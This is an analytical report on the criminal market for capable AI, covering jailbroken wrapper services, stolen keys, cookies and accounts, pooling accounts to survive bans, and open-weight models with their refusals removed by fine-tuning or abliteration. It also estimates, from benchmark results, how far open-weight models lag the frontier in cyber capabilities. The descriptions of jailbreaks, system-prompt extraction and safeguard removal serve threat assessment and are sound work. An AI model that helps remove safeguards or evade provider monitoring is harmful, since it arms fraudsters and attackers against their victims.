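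ThreatDown also argues that such a service is hard to shut down because the hosting company sees only traffic, the payment company sees only a payment, and a full takedown would require a dozen separate complaints. This is convincing for the hosting and payments, but less so for the model. The service relied mainly on Grok, so xAI could have disabled most of it alone. The operators would then have needed another xAI account or a different model. Either would have had its own safeguards, and the operators might have had to maintain a new jailbreak.

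### The other brands

Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, gained access to two chatbots that sellers had advertised as WormGPT on BreachForums, a popular criminal forum. The first, from October 2024, had a Telegram channel with about 7,500 members. Its system prompt instructed it not to answer as "the standard Mixtral model", and when questioned further, it gave technical details that match Mixtral's design. The second, from February 2025, named Grok as its model. Simonovich extracted its system prompt too, and a few days later found that the seller had rewritten it to try to keep it secret. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because all of it came from the chatbots themselves.

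The choice of model affects how long such a service can survive. Mistral cannot withdraw Mixtral because it is an open-weight model. Simonovich explains in The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* that xAI could in theory search for the hidden instructions and revoke the API keys of anyone using them. Sellers would then change the instructions.

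WormGPT 4 went on sale around 27 September 2025, at $50 a month or $220 for life. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that its developers would neither confirm nor deny using someone else's model. Lifetime access costs less than five months of the monthly plan, which would be a strange offer if the developers paid a supplier for every answer. It makes more sense if they don't expect the service to last, or if running it costs them very little.

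Unit 42 also examined KawaiiGPT, a free program on the code-sharing site GitHub that takes less than five minutes to set up. Its maker claimed to have built a custom model and reported more than 500 registered users. Unit 42 did not resolve whether the model was custom, but Ciancaglini and Sancho identify the program as a wrapper around DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2.

In the first half of 2026, the security company Trellix found MessiahGPT advertised on BreachForums as a model trained from scratch with no ethical constraints. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* includes technical details from the advert, such as 128 "experts" (specialised parts of the network) with 16 in use at a time, but Trellix could not verify any of them. Training a competitive model would be an odd investment for a service that starts at $8 a month. The advert compared MessiahGPT with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large, mostly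 on whether they refuse requests. Those models first came out in 2024, so even the seller was not claiming to match the frontier of 2026.

Luciferus appeared on the Exploit forum on 24 August 2026, advertised as running a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that Sophos could not verify this and suspected, with low confidence, that the service used one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Sophos used the cheapest tier to request a simple program for controlling someone else's computer remotely, and received source code with an explanation in Russian. The researchers did not run the code, so the test showed that Luciferus would comply with such a request but not how capable it was.

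| Service | Price | Underlying model | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT copy, October 2024 | subscription or single payment | Mixtral | strong, but only from the chatbot |
| WormGPT copy, February 2025 | – | Grok | strong, but only from the chatbot |
| WormGPT 4 | $50 a month, $220 for life | unknown | the developers won't say |
| KawaiiGPT | free | DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2 | established, against the maker's claim |
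| MessiahGPT | from $8 a month | "own model" | advertised only |
| Luciferus | $22 to $75 a month | "own model", possibly Qwen | advertised only; Qwen is a low-confidence guess |

Prices for Luciferus start at $35 on the forum and $22 on its website, and Sophos could not explain the difference. Some sellers deliver nothing, and buyers usually cannot check the model before paying.

### Stolen keys and Storm-2139

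Some sellers avoid the provider's bill by using stolen API keys. Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* defines LLMjacking as the hijacking of language models through stolen keys. Customers of AI services sometimes accidentally make their keys public. Google Threat Intelligence Group also found attackers regularly harvesting keys from poorly secured open-source programs that connect users to several AI services. Some of these programs are popular in countries where the government blocks the official products.

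The best-documented case is a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and two months later named four of them, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the network collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to get into their AI accounts, changed what the services would do, and resold access. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint* identifies the services as Microsoft's Azure version of OpenAI's models and the image generator DALL-E.

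Microsoft divides the members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and resold them, often at several price levels; and users. The division of labour resembles that of jailbreak-as-a-service, except that the account belonged to a victim. The users mostly wanted sexual images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities. For this they needed a good commercial image generator with its safeguards bypassed, but not a model with advanced hacking ability.

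A court order let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on, and when the court papers became public in January 2025, some members began to blame one another. Some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, while others emailed the lawyers to denounce their associates. One email mentioned a shared access point with more than 3,500 users, though the writer was accusing rivals and may have exaggerated. The quarrels show that the lawsuit alarmed this group. Microsoft presents them as proof of a powerful deterrent, but it is doubtful that the lawsuit deterred anyone else, because sellers were freely advertising the same kind of access in 2026.

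### The market in accounts and credits

The most detailed prices are for Claude. Trellix found a trader on Exploit who used a bot to buy session cookies, files that keep a user logged in and let anyone with a copy into the account without a password. The trader paid according to the victim's subscription and how much of its usage allowance had been used.

| Claude plan | Up to 50% used | 50% to 95% used | 95% or more used |
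|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $2 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Max 5x | $18 | $7 | $3 |
| Max 20x | $35 | $14 | $5 |

These are the wholesale prices the trader paid thieves. Anthropic introduced the three plans at $20, $100 and $200 a month, so a thief received at most 10% to 18% of what the victim had paid, depending on the plan. Prices this low suggest that stolen cookies are plentiful or that they soon stop working. The trader offered to buy unlimited quantities every day, but nobody outside the trade knows how many were sold.

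Sellers also offer discounted API access. One service in Trellix's survey offered it for 65% less than the official price and promised to add no filters of its own. That spares the buyer the extra moderation some resellers add, but the provider's safeguards still apply. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* quotes another seller who advertised official keys at 80% off. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes two sellers who offered access to several models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Both were new to the forums, but their posts quickly attracted interest and endorsements.

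ReliaQuest also reports demand for accounts in the programmes through which OpenAI and Anthropic give vetted security professionals fewer refusals on legitimate security work. In one thread, a forum user called these accounts the only stable option, and another claimed to have paid $500 for one. A seller then offered them at $140 and later raised the price to $600, citing high demand. ReliaQuest could not verify that the accounts existed, and raising the price is a common sales trick. If they are genuine, they are probably the most useful product in this market, because the buyer gets a strong model with some safeguards already relaxed. The vetting may also make them easier to trace, because the provider has a verified person or company to contact if someone misuses an account.

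A $600 account costs many times more than the best stolen cookie. Part of the difference is that accounts are sold at retail prices and cookies at wholesale, and an account may last longer. Even so, the price difference suggests that buyers will pay a lot to avoid refusals.

### Surviving a ban

Providers watch for suspicious accounts, so the largest users of unauthorised access try to make each account expendable. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes two hacking groups linked to China that did this. One tried a publicly available program that automatically registers premium accounts, gets through the verification checks and then cancels, giving the group a supply of disposable accounts. The other used software that pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI behind a single connection. If a provider bans one account, the group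 can keep working through the others.

Pooling also makes misuse harder to recognise, because it mixes the requests of many people and spreads each person's requests over many accounts. Trellix points out that stolen cookies also make requests look as if they come from a real customer. But the customer may notice that the allowance is running out or that the bill has jumped, and can then log out every device or cancel the key. Google Threat Intelligence Group adds that providers can detect pooling services using information about the networks behind them. These groups have more skill and money than most criminals, but the software they used was free for anyone to download.

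Revocation is a bigger problem for anyone who cannot replace a key quickly. Some recent malware sends requests to a commercial model from the victim's computer, using a key stored in the program. Ciancaglini and Sancho expect providers to revoke such keys as soon as they discover the attack, which would disable that function in every copy at once, so they doubt the technique will become common. A chatbot seller, by contrast, can restore service for all customers by putting one new key on the server.

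### Estimating the lag

For these services, the model lag can be close to zero, because a seller can rent or steal access to a new model on the day it goes on public sale. In its survey of the first half of 2026, Trellix found forum threads where sellers offered access to GPT-5.6 and a new Claude model. Trellix identifies the Claude model as the restricted Claude Mythos in the text, but as Claude Fable 5 in a screenshot caption. Fable 5 is much more plausible because Anthropic sells it to the public. It came out on 9 June, so resold access may have appeared within three weeks.

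The delivered lag is harder to estimate because nobody seems to have published a benchmark comparing any of these services with frontier models. The closest is still Lin and colleagues' study of the 2023 services. Sancho and colleagues tried Xanthorox on a handful of tasks without scoring the results, and the tests of WormGPT 4 and Luciferus were smaller still. The age of the underlying model gives a rough minimum for the lag, because a wrapper with little useful fine-tuning is unlikely to outperform the model it uses.

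On this basis, Kriminal was well behind the frontier, although ThreatDown writes that services like this put frontier AI in the hands of anyone who can afford a cheap subscription. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July, so Kriminal's main model was 18 or 13 months old, depending on the version, when ThreatDown published its findings in August 2026. The two models that Kriminal reached through OpenRouter dated from late 2024. The operators could have switched to something newer, but they may have stayed with an old model because their jailbreak still worked on it or because customers couldn't tell the difference.

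The lag estimate for Xanthorox assumes that it ran on Gemini 1.0 Pro, which is doubtful. In Google's own tests, that model scored above GPT-3.5 and below GPT-4, so the first frontier model to match or beat it was GPT-4, released in March 2023. Xanthorox went on open sale in February 2025, giving a delivered lag of about 23 months. It may well have used a later Gemini model, in which case the lag was shorter.

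Refusals and interruptions add to these figures. Suppose a model can complete 70% of a set of tasks, but the service fails on 40% of requests because the jailbreak doesn't hold or the seller has lost an account. The buyer then gets 42% of the tasks done, a level that an older frontier model may have reached a year or more before. Buyers can repeat a refused request, but on a service like Kriminal each attempt uses part of the monthly allowance. Sellers can also secretly pass cheaper requests to weaker models. Kriminal's code included a small version of Grok 3 among its models, and a customer would have had no easy way to know which model had answered.

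A resold account can have a much shorter delivered lag, perhaps a few weeks, if the buyer's requests look harmless enough for the provider to allow them. For openly malicious requests, the newest model may be less useful than an older one. The forum user who praised vetted accounts was referring to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The same user accepted that Fable 5 was "smarter" but considered it useless to anyone who couldn't get past its restrictions. ReliaQuest concludes that imperfect safeguards are still worthwhile because they can push criminals towards weaker models. It found that many forum users were already moving to uncensored open-weight models, despite their weaker performance.

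## Open-weight models with their safeguards removed

Criminals who run an open-weight model privately avoid the jailbreak sellers, stolen API keys and bans that come with misusing commercial models. But they usually have to settle for a weaker model, because the strongest open-weight models are too large for ordinary computers.

### Why the safeguards come off

A chatbot refuses some requests because its developer, after the main training, trained it further on examples of good behaviour, including refusals. Both stages adjust the same weights, so anyone who has the weights can adjust them again to remove the refusals. This takes far less computing than the original training because the model is already able to write the emails or code that it refuses to write.

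Filters, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, which a private copy of the model never contacts. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* adds that a developer can patch a closed model when a jailbreak becomes known. With an open-weight model, the developer can only release a safer version and hope people switch to it.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues describe the main ways of making an uncensored model. Some people fine-tune a model on harmful examples, or on ordinary conversations with every refusal deleted. A newer method, abliteration, needs no further training. Refusals depend largely on a single pattern in the model's internal activity, and abliteration suppresses that pattern. Merging can combine an uncensored model with one that reasons better. Compression, which usually stores the weights less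 precisely, lets people run an uncensored model on less powerful computers, but doesn't itself remove safeguards.

### The models on Hugging Face

Lin and colleagues searched for uncensored models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models. The site hosted more than 700,000 language models in June 2024. Installing one takes at least ten minutes, so a single machine would have needed 13 years just to install them all. The researchers instead looked at how each model was made. A model's page often lists the older model it was based on and the data used to fine-tune it. If both are uncensored, the new model probably is too, even if its page doesn't mention this.

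The researchers collected 17,104 models, most of them by searching for terms such as "uncensored", and linked them in a network with 1,309 related datasets. They trained a classifier on 2,436 models they had already labelled, half of them uncensored. The classifier used each model's description and those of its relatives. In tests on labelled models, it was right 99% of the time, compared with 74% for a simple keyword search.

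The classifier labelled 11,598 models as uncensored. The researchers had searched for such models deliberately, so this count doesn't show how common they are on Hugging Face. It also overstates their variety, since 8,647 were compressed versions, nearly all of them made from models that were already uncensored. That leaves about 2,950 others. The number of new uncensored models appearing each month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Of the 5,294 models with a published configuration file, 53% used the design of Meta's Llama, 22% that of Mistral and 10% that of Alibaba's Qwen2.

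The download figures are even easier to misread. Lin and colleagues count every model without proper safeguards as uncensored, whether or not anyone has altered it. The models averaged 15,461 downloads, which implies about 179 million in total. The ten most popular accounted for nearly half of these, while about 92% of the models had no more than 10,000 downloads each. The most popular, with almost 20 million, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that its developer released without safeguards. GPT-J, the model behind WormGPT, is another base model and had 5.9 million. Nobody had removed anything from either model, and people download such models as a starting point for all kinds of projects.

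### How far the alterations work

To check the labels, the researchers put 55 harmful requests to 84 uncensored models and 22 models with safeguards. They counted a response as an answer if it contained none of 227 typical refusal phrases. By this measure, the uncensored models answered 69% of the requests and the others 23%. For requests about malware, the figures were 89% and 30%. The researchers also used GPT-4o to rate the responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The average was 4.2 for the uncensored models and 1.9 for the others.

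The 69% is probably too low. If the remaining 31% had been real refusals with a score of 1, the average harmfulness across all responses could not have exceeded 3.8. The phrase list includes "harmful to human beings", so some harmful answers that came with a warning may have counted as refusals.

The table shows how many models the researchers attributed to each method, and how often a sample of those models answered harmful requests compared with the original models.

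| Method | Models found | Original models answered | Altered models answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 1,620 | 21% | 78% |
| Abliteration | 548 | 13% | 68% |
| Merging | 744 | 62% | 66% |
| Compression | 8,647 | 72% | 68% |

Fine-tuning and abliteration made a large difference. The merged and compressed models mostly came from models that already answered, so the figures changed little.

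Lin and colleagues didn't measure whether the alterations made the models less capable, and their harm scores can't show this because a program can look dangerous even if it doesn't run. FreedomGPT, the 2023 service built on an uncensored version of Llama 2, rarely refused but mostly wrote broken code. However, Lin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, Shadow Alignment, in which fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data removed a model's refusals without making it less helpful. This suggests that FreedomGPT's code failed mainly because Llama 2 was weak, and that a strong model would keep most of its ability after its refusals were removed.

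Compression can also reduce a model's ability, depending on how far it goes. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran a strong Chinese open-weight model at half its original precision and still reproduced the developer's results on two benchmarks. People who run models on home computers often compress them much further, which usually lowers accuracy more.

### Applications and home-made substitutes

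The researchers also looked for websites that used these models. They found 188 that appeared to offer uncensored text, identified the models behind 65 of them, and confirmed that 52 used at least one uncensored open-weight model. They found another 229 programs on GitHub, most of which had harmless purposes. By the researchers' narrower count, 43 of the websites and 14 of the GitHub programs offered malicious services, fewer than the hundreds of malicious applications mentioned in the paper's abstract.

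Most of those services were sexual. Thirty-seven of the websites offered erotic role-play, and 29 of these included characters that users could use to simulate child sexual abuse. Ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Similarly, the models' makers labelled 3,446 of them for erotic role-play and 413 for offensive cybersecurity.

The websites also tended to use small, old models. The most common, on 18 of the 52 sites, was a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023. Muah.AI, a role-play site with more than 14,000 active users, ran uncensored versions of small Mistral and Llama models under new names. Its subscriptions cost from $19.99 to $99.99 a month, and the more expensive ones added GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The operators evidently expected customers to pay more for stronger models, even on a site whose main attraction was its lack of restrictions.

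Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums, and only 32 concerned uncensored models. Twenty of these promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to services such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, recommending 60 models in total. One user shared a script for a free "DarkGPT" and suggested four uncensored models to run it with, the largest with 13 billion parameters. WormGPT had cost around €100 a month, so a user who already owned a suitable computer could save a lot of money. But the threads don't show how many readers followed the advice or what they did with the results.

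### What GLM-5.2 refused before anyone altered it

Removing safeguards matters only if the model has them. In 2026 the nonprofit SaferAI tested an unaltered copy of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (knowledge that can be used for both medicine and weapons). By comparison, Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking benchmark with it.

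CAISI found GLM-5.2 less permissive. In its tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It also declined some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than the American models did. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw.

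The wording of the tasks probably explains most of the difference in the hacking results. Exploit tasks resemble security research, while requests to sabotage a named kind of victim don't. SaferAI's tasks were presumably closer to security research. A criminal who knows how to describe an attack as security work therefore has little need for an altered GLM-5.2, which mainly helps people who ask directly for what they want.

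Defenders can also benefit from the lack of refusals. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2 in July after a commercial frontier model refused to help.

Z.ai was more cautious with the next version, GLM-5.3. It delayed releasing the weights by two weeks in August to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, still got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so they had an interest in this comparison. But their main finding about GLM-5.3 fits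 with what SaferAI and CAISI found in its predecessor.

Stronger refusal training would not have helped for long. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) cites a cost of about $1,200 to remove GLM-5.3's safeguards completely. The French news site Le Fil IA (2026) reported that unrestricted versions were circulating online by 30 September, about a month after the weights came out. Its report is a machine-written summary of another outlet's article, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it is entirely plausible at that price. If it is right, removing the safeguards adds weeks at most to the model lag.

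### The best open-weight model and the ones people run at home

Most people cannot run GLM-5.2 on their own computers. PulseAugur's *Z.ai releases open-weight GLM-5.2 coding model amid government clampdown* gives its size as 744 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the precision CAISI used, the weights alone take up 744 gigabytes of memory, while a top gaming graphics card has about 32. Only part of the network works on each word, which PulseAugur suggests makes the model more manageable. This design speeds up the answers, but the computer still has to store the whole model. CAISI ran it on several types of data-centre chip.

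A 13-billion-parameter model of the kind forum users recommended needs about seven gigabytes when heavily compressed, so it fits on an ordinary gaming computer. Cisco Talos names Llama 2 Uncensored and WhiteRabbitNeo as uncensored models that criminals can run or have adopted. WhiteRabbitNeo's makers market it to security teams. Talos also concludes that limited hardware is one reason many criminals prefer to abuse commercial models.

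Models that run on home computers are improving too. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model for computers with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI reported that it performed about as well as o3-mini, a commercial model released six months earlier. A person at home could therefore run a model far better than Llama 2, though still well below the frontier at the time.

Even very small models can do narrow jobs. Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, tested seven models with at most 1.5 billion parameters on two programming tasks: listing the files on a computer and creating a backdoor, a hidden way back into it. With the most helpful instructions, the best model almost always produced at least one working program in five attempts. But in these tests the researchers had also laid out the algorithm, so the model only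 had to turn it into code.

The researchers chose such small models to find out whether malware could carry its own model. A built-in model would need no API key, so no provider could disable it. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe an earlier attempt, PromptLock, which turned out to be an academic demonstration by New York University. It downloaded an 11-gigabyte model onto every computer it infected, which a victim's security team would probably notice. Hortea and colleagues conclude that even their much smaller models are too demanding for widespread use in malware.

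### Trend Micro's comparison

At the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho wrote that people could download several uncensored models and run them locally, but that none was as powerful as a fine-tuned Gemini model like the one behind Xanthorox. They gave no test results for this comparison, and its accuracy depends on which Gemini version Xanthorox used.

If Xanthorox was running on Gemini 1.0 Pro, as their colleagues had inferred, the judgment was probably already wrong. Google reported that Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 68% of the same 164 programming problems of which GPT-J had solved 11%. Meta reported that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 solved 82%, and an uncensored copy of that model was on Hugging Face in 2024. If Xanthorox had moved to one of Google's best models of 2025, the judgment was much more reasonable, at least for models that fit on a home computer.

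That no longer holds for the strongest open-weight models. CAISI rates GLM-5.2 as similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, about when Ciancaglini and Sancho made their comparison. GLM-5.3 is even closer to the frontier. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it scored 60 on a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, against 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kriminal's customers were still getting Grok 3 or Grok 4 that August, so a criminal able to host GLM-5.3 would probably have had a better model than the one Kriminal was selling.

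As long as its jailbreak works, a service built on a recent commercial model is probably still more capable than any open-weight model that someone can run on one gaming computer. The largest open-weight models are more useful to groups that can rent or buy the hardware to run them, or to sellers who host a model for many customers.

There is little public evidence that criminals have used the best of these models to much effect. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that, as of 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But the weights had been available for little more than a month, and investigators often take longer than that to reconstruct an attack. They may also never learn which model an attacker used, because a private copy leaves no records with a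 provider.

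## How far the best open-weight models trail in cyber tests

Closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, have had the best results in every round of hacking tests that AISI has run since 2023. In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of the gap, which put open-weight models four to seven months behind. It tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April, and GLM-5.2, released in June. Each looked like the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out.

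The estimate measures model lag. It shows how capable a model criminals could obtain, but not whether any of them have obtained it or could use it well.

### Seventy short tasks

The first part of the test had 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, attacking a website, breaking encryption, or working out what a program does without its source code (reverse engineering). AISI grades each task's difficulty by the kind of person who could typically solve it.

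| Difficulty | Who could typically solve it | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | someone with one to three years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | someone with three to ten years | 19 |
| Expert | someone with more than ten years | 8 |

AISI gave each model five attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and averaged the success rates. It then looked for the closed models with the most similar results. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which both came out on 5 February 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so it trailed them by 4.3 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out exactly five months earlier.

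AISI has 96 such tasks but used only the 70 it could compare with older results. When it ran all 96 with a much larger limit of 50 million tokens per task, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones. GLM-5.2 also matched its two counterparts at each of the four difficulty levels, although the eight expert tasks are too few for a precise comparison.

### The Last Ones

AISI also had the models attempt a complete attack on a simulated company network, an exercise it calls "The Last Ones". The network has about 20 computers in four separate parts, and the attack takes 32 steps, each of which depends on earlier ones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The models start with access to one part of the network, so the exercise doesn't cover breaking in. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI averaged the number of steps completed.

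GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was 6.7 months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, 6.8 months before it. V4-Pro's lag on this exercise was therefore at least that long, and probably longer, because Sonnet 4.5 was not at the frontier for hacking even when it came out.

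| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Model lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 (16 June 2026) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February 2026) | 4.3 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro (24 April 2026) | Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 5.0 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | none: worse than Sonnet 4.5 (29 September 2025) | at least 6.8 months |

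AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks, though the other networks gave broadly similar results. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The difference matters for judging the risk, because a person working with the model could keep track of the plan but might not be able to supply a missing skill.

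The simulated networks have no active defenders, which makes the attack easier for open and closed models alike, so the lag should be more reliable than the number of steps completed. A more likely source of bias is that AISI did not tune the open-weight models, which would make the lag look slightly too long. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI retried until it complied, so refusals had little effect.

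### The price of an attempt

The open-weight models were cheaper to run, in one case far cheaper. For the short tasks, AISI compared costs only on tasks that both models in a pair had solved on every attempt.

| Job | Closed model | Open-weight model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
| One short task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | 45 |
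| One run of The Last Ones | Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 | 1.8 |
| One run of The Last Ones | Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | 71 |

At these prices, an attacker could give V4-Pro 45 attempts at a short task for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5. Extra attempts make up for some failures, but they don't help with a step the model never manages. Harder tasks also cost much more. *Open-weight models* reports that when Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, the cost was roughly $1,000 for each version of the browser.

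AISI based the comparison on the developers' advertised prices for their own services but ran the open-weight models with other hosting companies, so the true costs may have been different. A criminal's costs could also differ, because someone with a stolen API key pays nothing for either kind of model, while someone who wants privacy has to pay for hardware even when it is idle. The newest open-weight models aren't always cheaper than closed ones. Willison, a programmer who reviews new models, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model from OpenAI.

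### Epoch AI's longer figure

GLM-5.3 came out at the end of August, after AISI's tests. In October Barry estimated that it was six to seven months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores this estimate is based on in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
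| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | by October 2026 | 171 |

Epoch AI got its lag of six to seven months by counting back from mid-October to the spring, when the frontier was at GLM-5.3's level, between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Nearly two of those months passed after GLM-5.3's release. The first public model to score at least 160 was GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April, about four months before GLM-5.3's weights. If the frontier had instead risen steadily between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, it would have passed 160 in early April, and the lag would still be slightly under five months. Counted from release to release, Epoch AI's scores therefore agree well with the results of AISI's short tasks.

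Neither count is very precise. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests. If GLM-5.3 had scored three points lower, it would have been matched with GPT-5.4, and its lag at release would have been nearly six months.

### Hacking and general ability

Epoch AI estimates shorter lags for general ability. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models were about three months, or around seven points, behind on its general index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the gap had averaged four months and eight points since January 2026.

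The increase from three months to four is too small to mean much. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores as new results come in, so even the size of a point changes. OpenAI's o3 was about six points below GPT-5 in the 2025 data, but the two were less than three points apart in the 2026 data. The uncertainty in each model's score is also large. In the 2026 data, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 has a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. The first closed model to score at least 151.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points less, it would have matched GPT-5 instead, and its lag would have been more than eight months.

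CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was less far behind in hacking than overall. Its assessment, completed in the same month as AISI's, put the model level with Opus 4.6 in hacking and with GPT-5.2 overall. Measured between release dates, GLM-5.2 lagged those models by 4.3 months in hacking and 6.1 months overall. Epoch AI's figures could be read as showing the opposite pattern, with open-weight models further behind in hacking than in other subjects.

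CAISI's method gives each model a single ability score and each task a single difficulty. The chance that a model succeeds depends only on the difference between the two:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the scores that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points better should solve it ten times out of eleven. The method can compare models that haven't all taken the same tests. But it assumes that a better model is better at everything, so a single score can hide large differences between skills.

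GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by more on the harder of two cyber tests. It solved 39% of a set of hacking puzzles, against 48% for Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, a harder test of building exploits, it scored 21%, against 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model gets a vulnerable version and the fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches, from causing a crash to running code of its own. Nearly all the models scored above 95% on CAISI's mathematics tests, which are too easy to show a lag even if there is one.

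AISI planned to repeat its measurement on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, once the company released the weights at the end of July. CAISI tested K3 and found that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, beating GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5 had already scored higher in April. K3 was therefore at least three months behind public models on this test when its weights were due, and further behind if an earlier closed model had also passed 32%.

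Tests of GLM-5.3 show the same difference between short and long jobs as AISI's tests. Z.ai trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to Axios, Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, which was higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But it scored lower than both on ExploitBench. Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading closed models.

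Criminals can therefore get closer to frontier performance when they need a model to find one flaw or analyse one program than when they want it to run a whole attack unaided. The shorter jobs still require someone who knows what to ask for and how to use the answer.

### Public and private benchmarks

Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions their developers have had less chance to train on. A 2026 analysis of nine public and eight private benchmarks found that open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. These estimates come from about 110 measurements of the time between the first closed model passing a score threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. Each benchmark had a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. For example, OpenAI's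 o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

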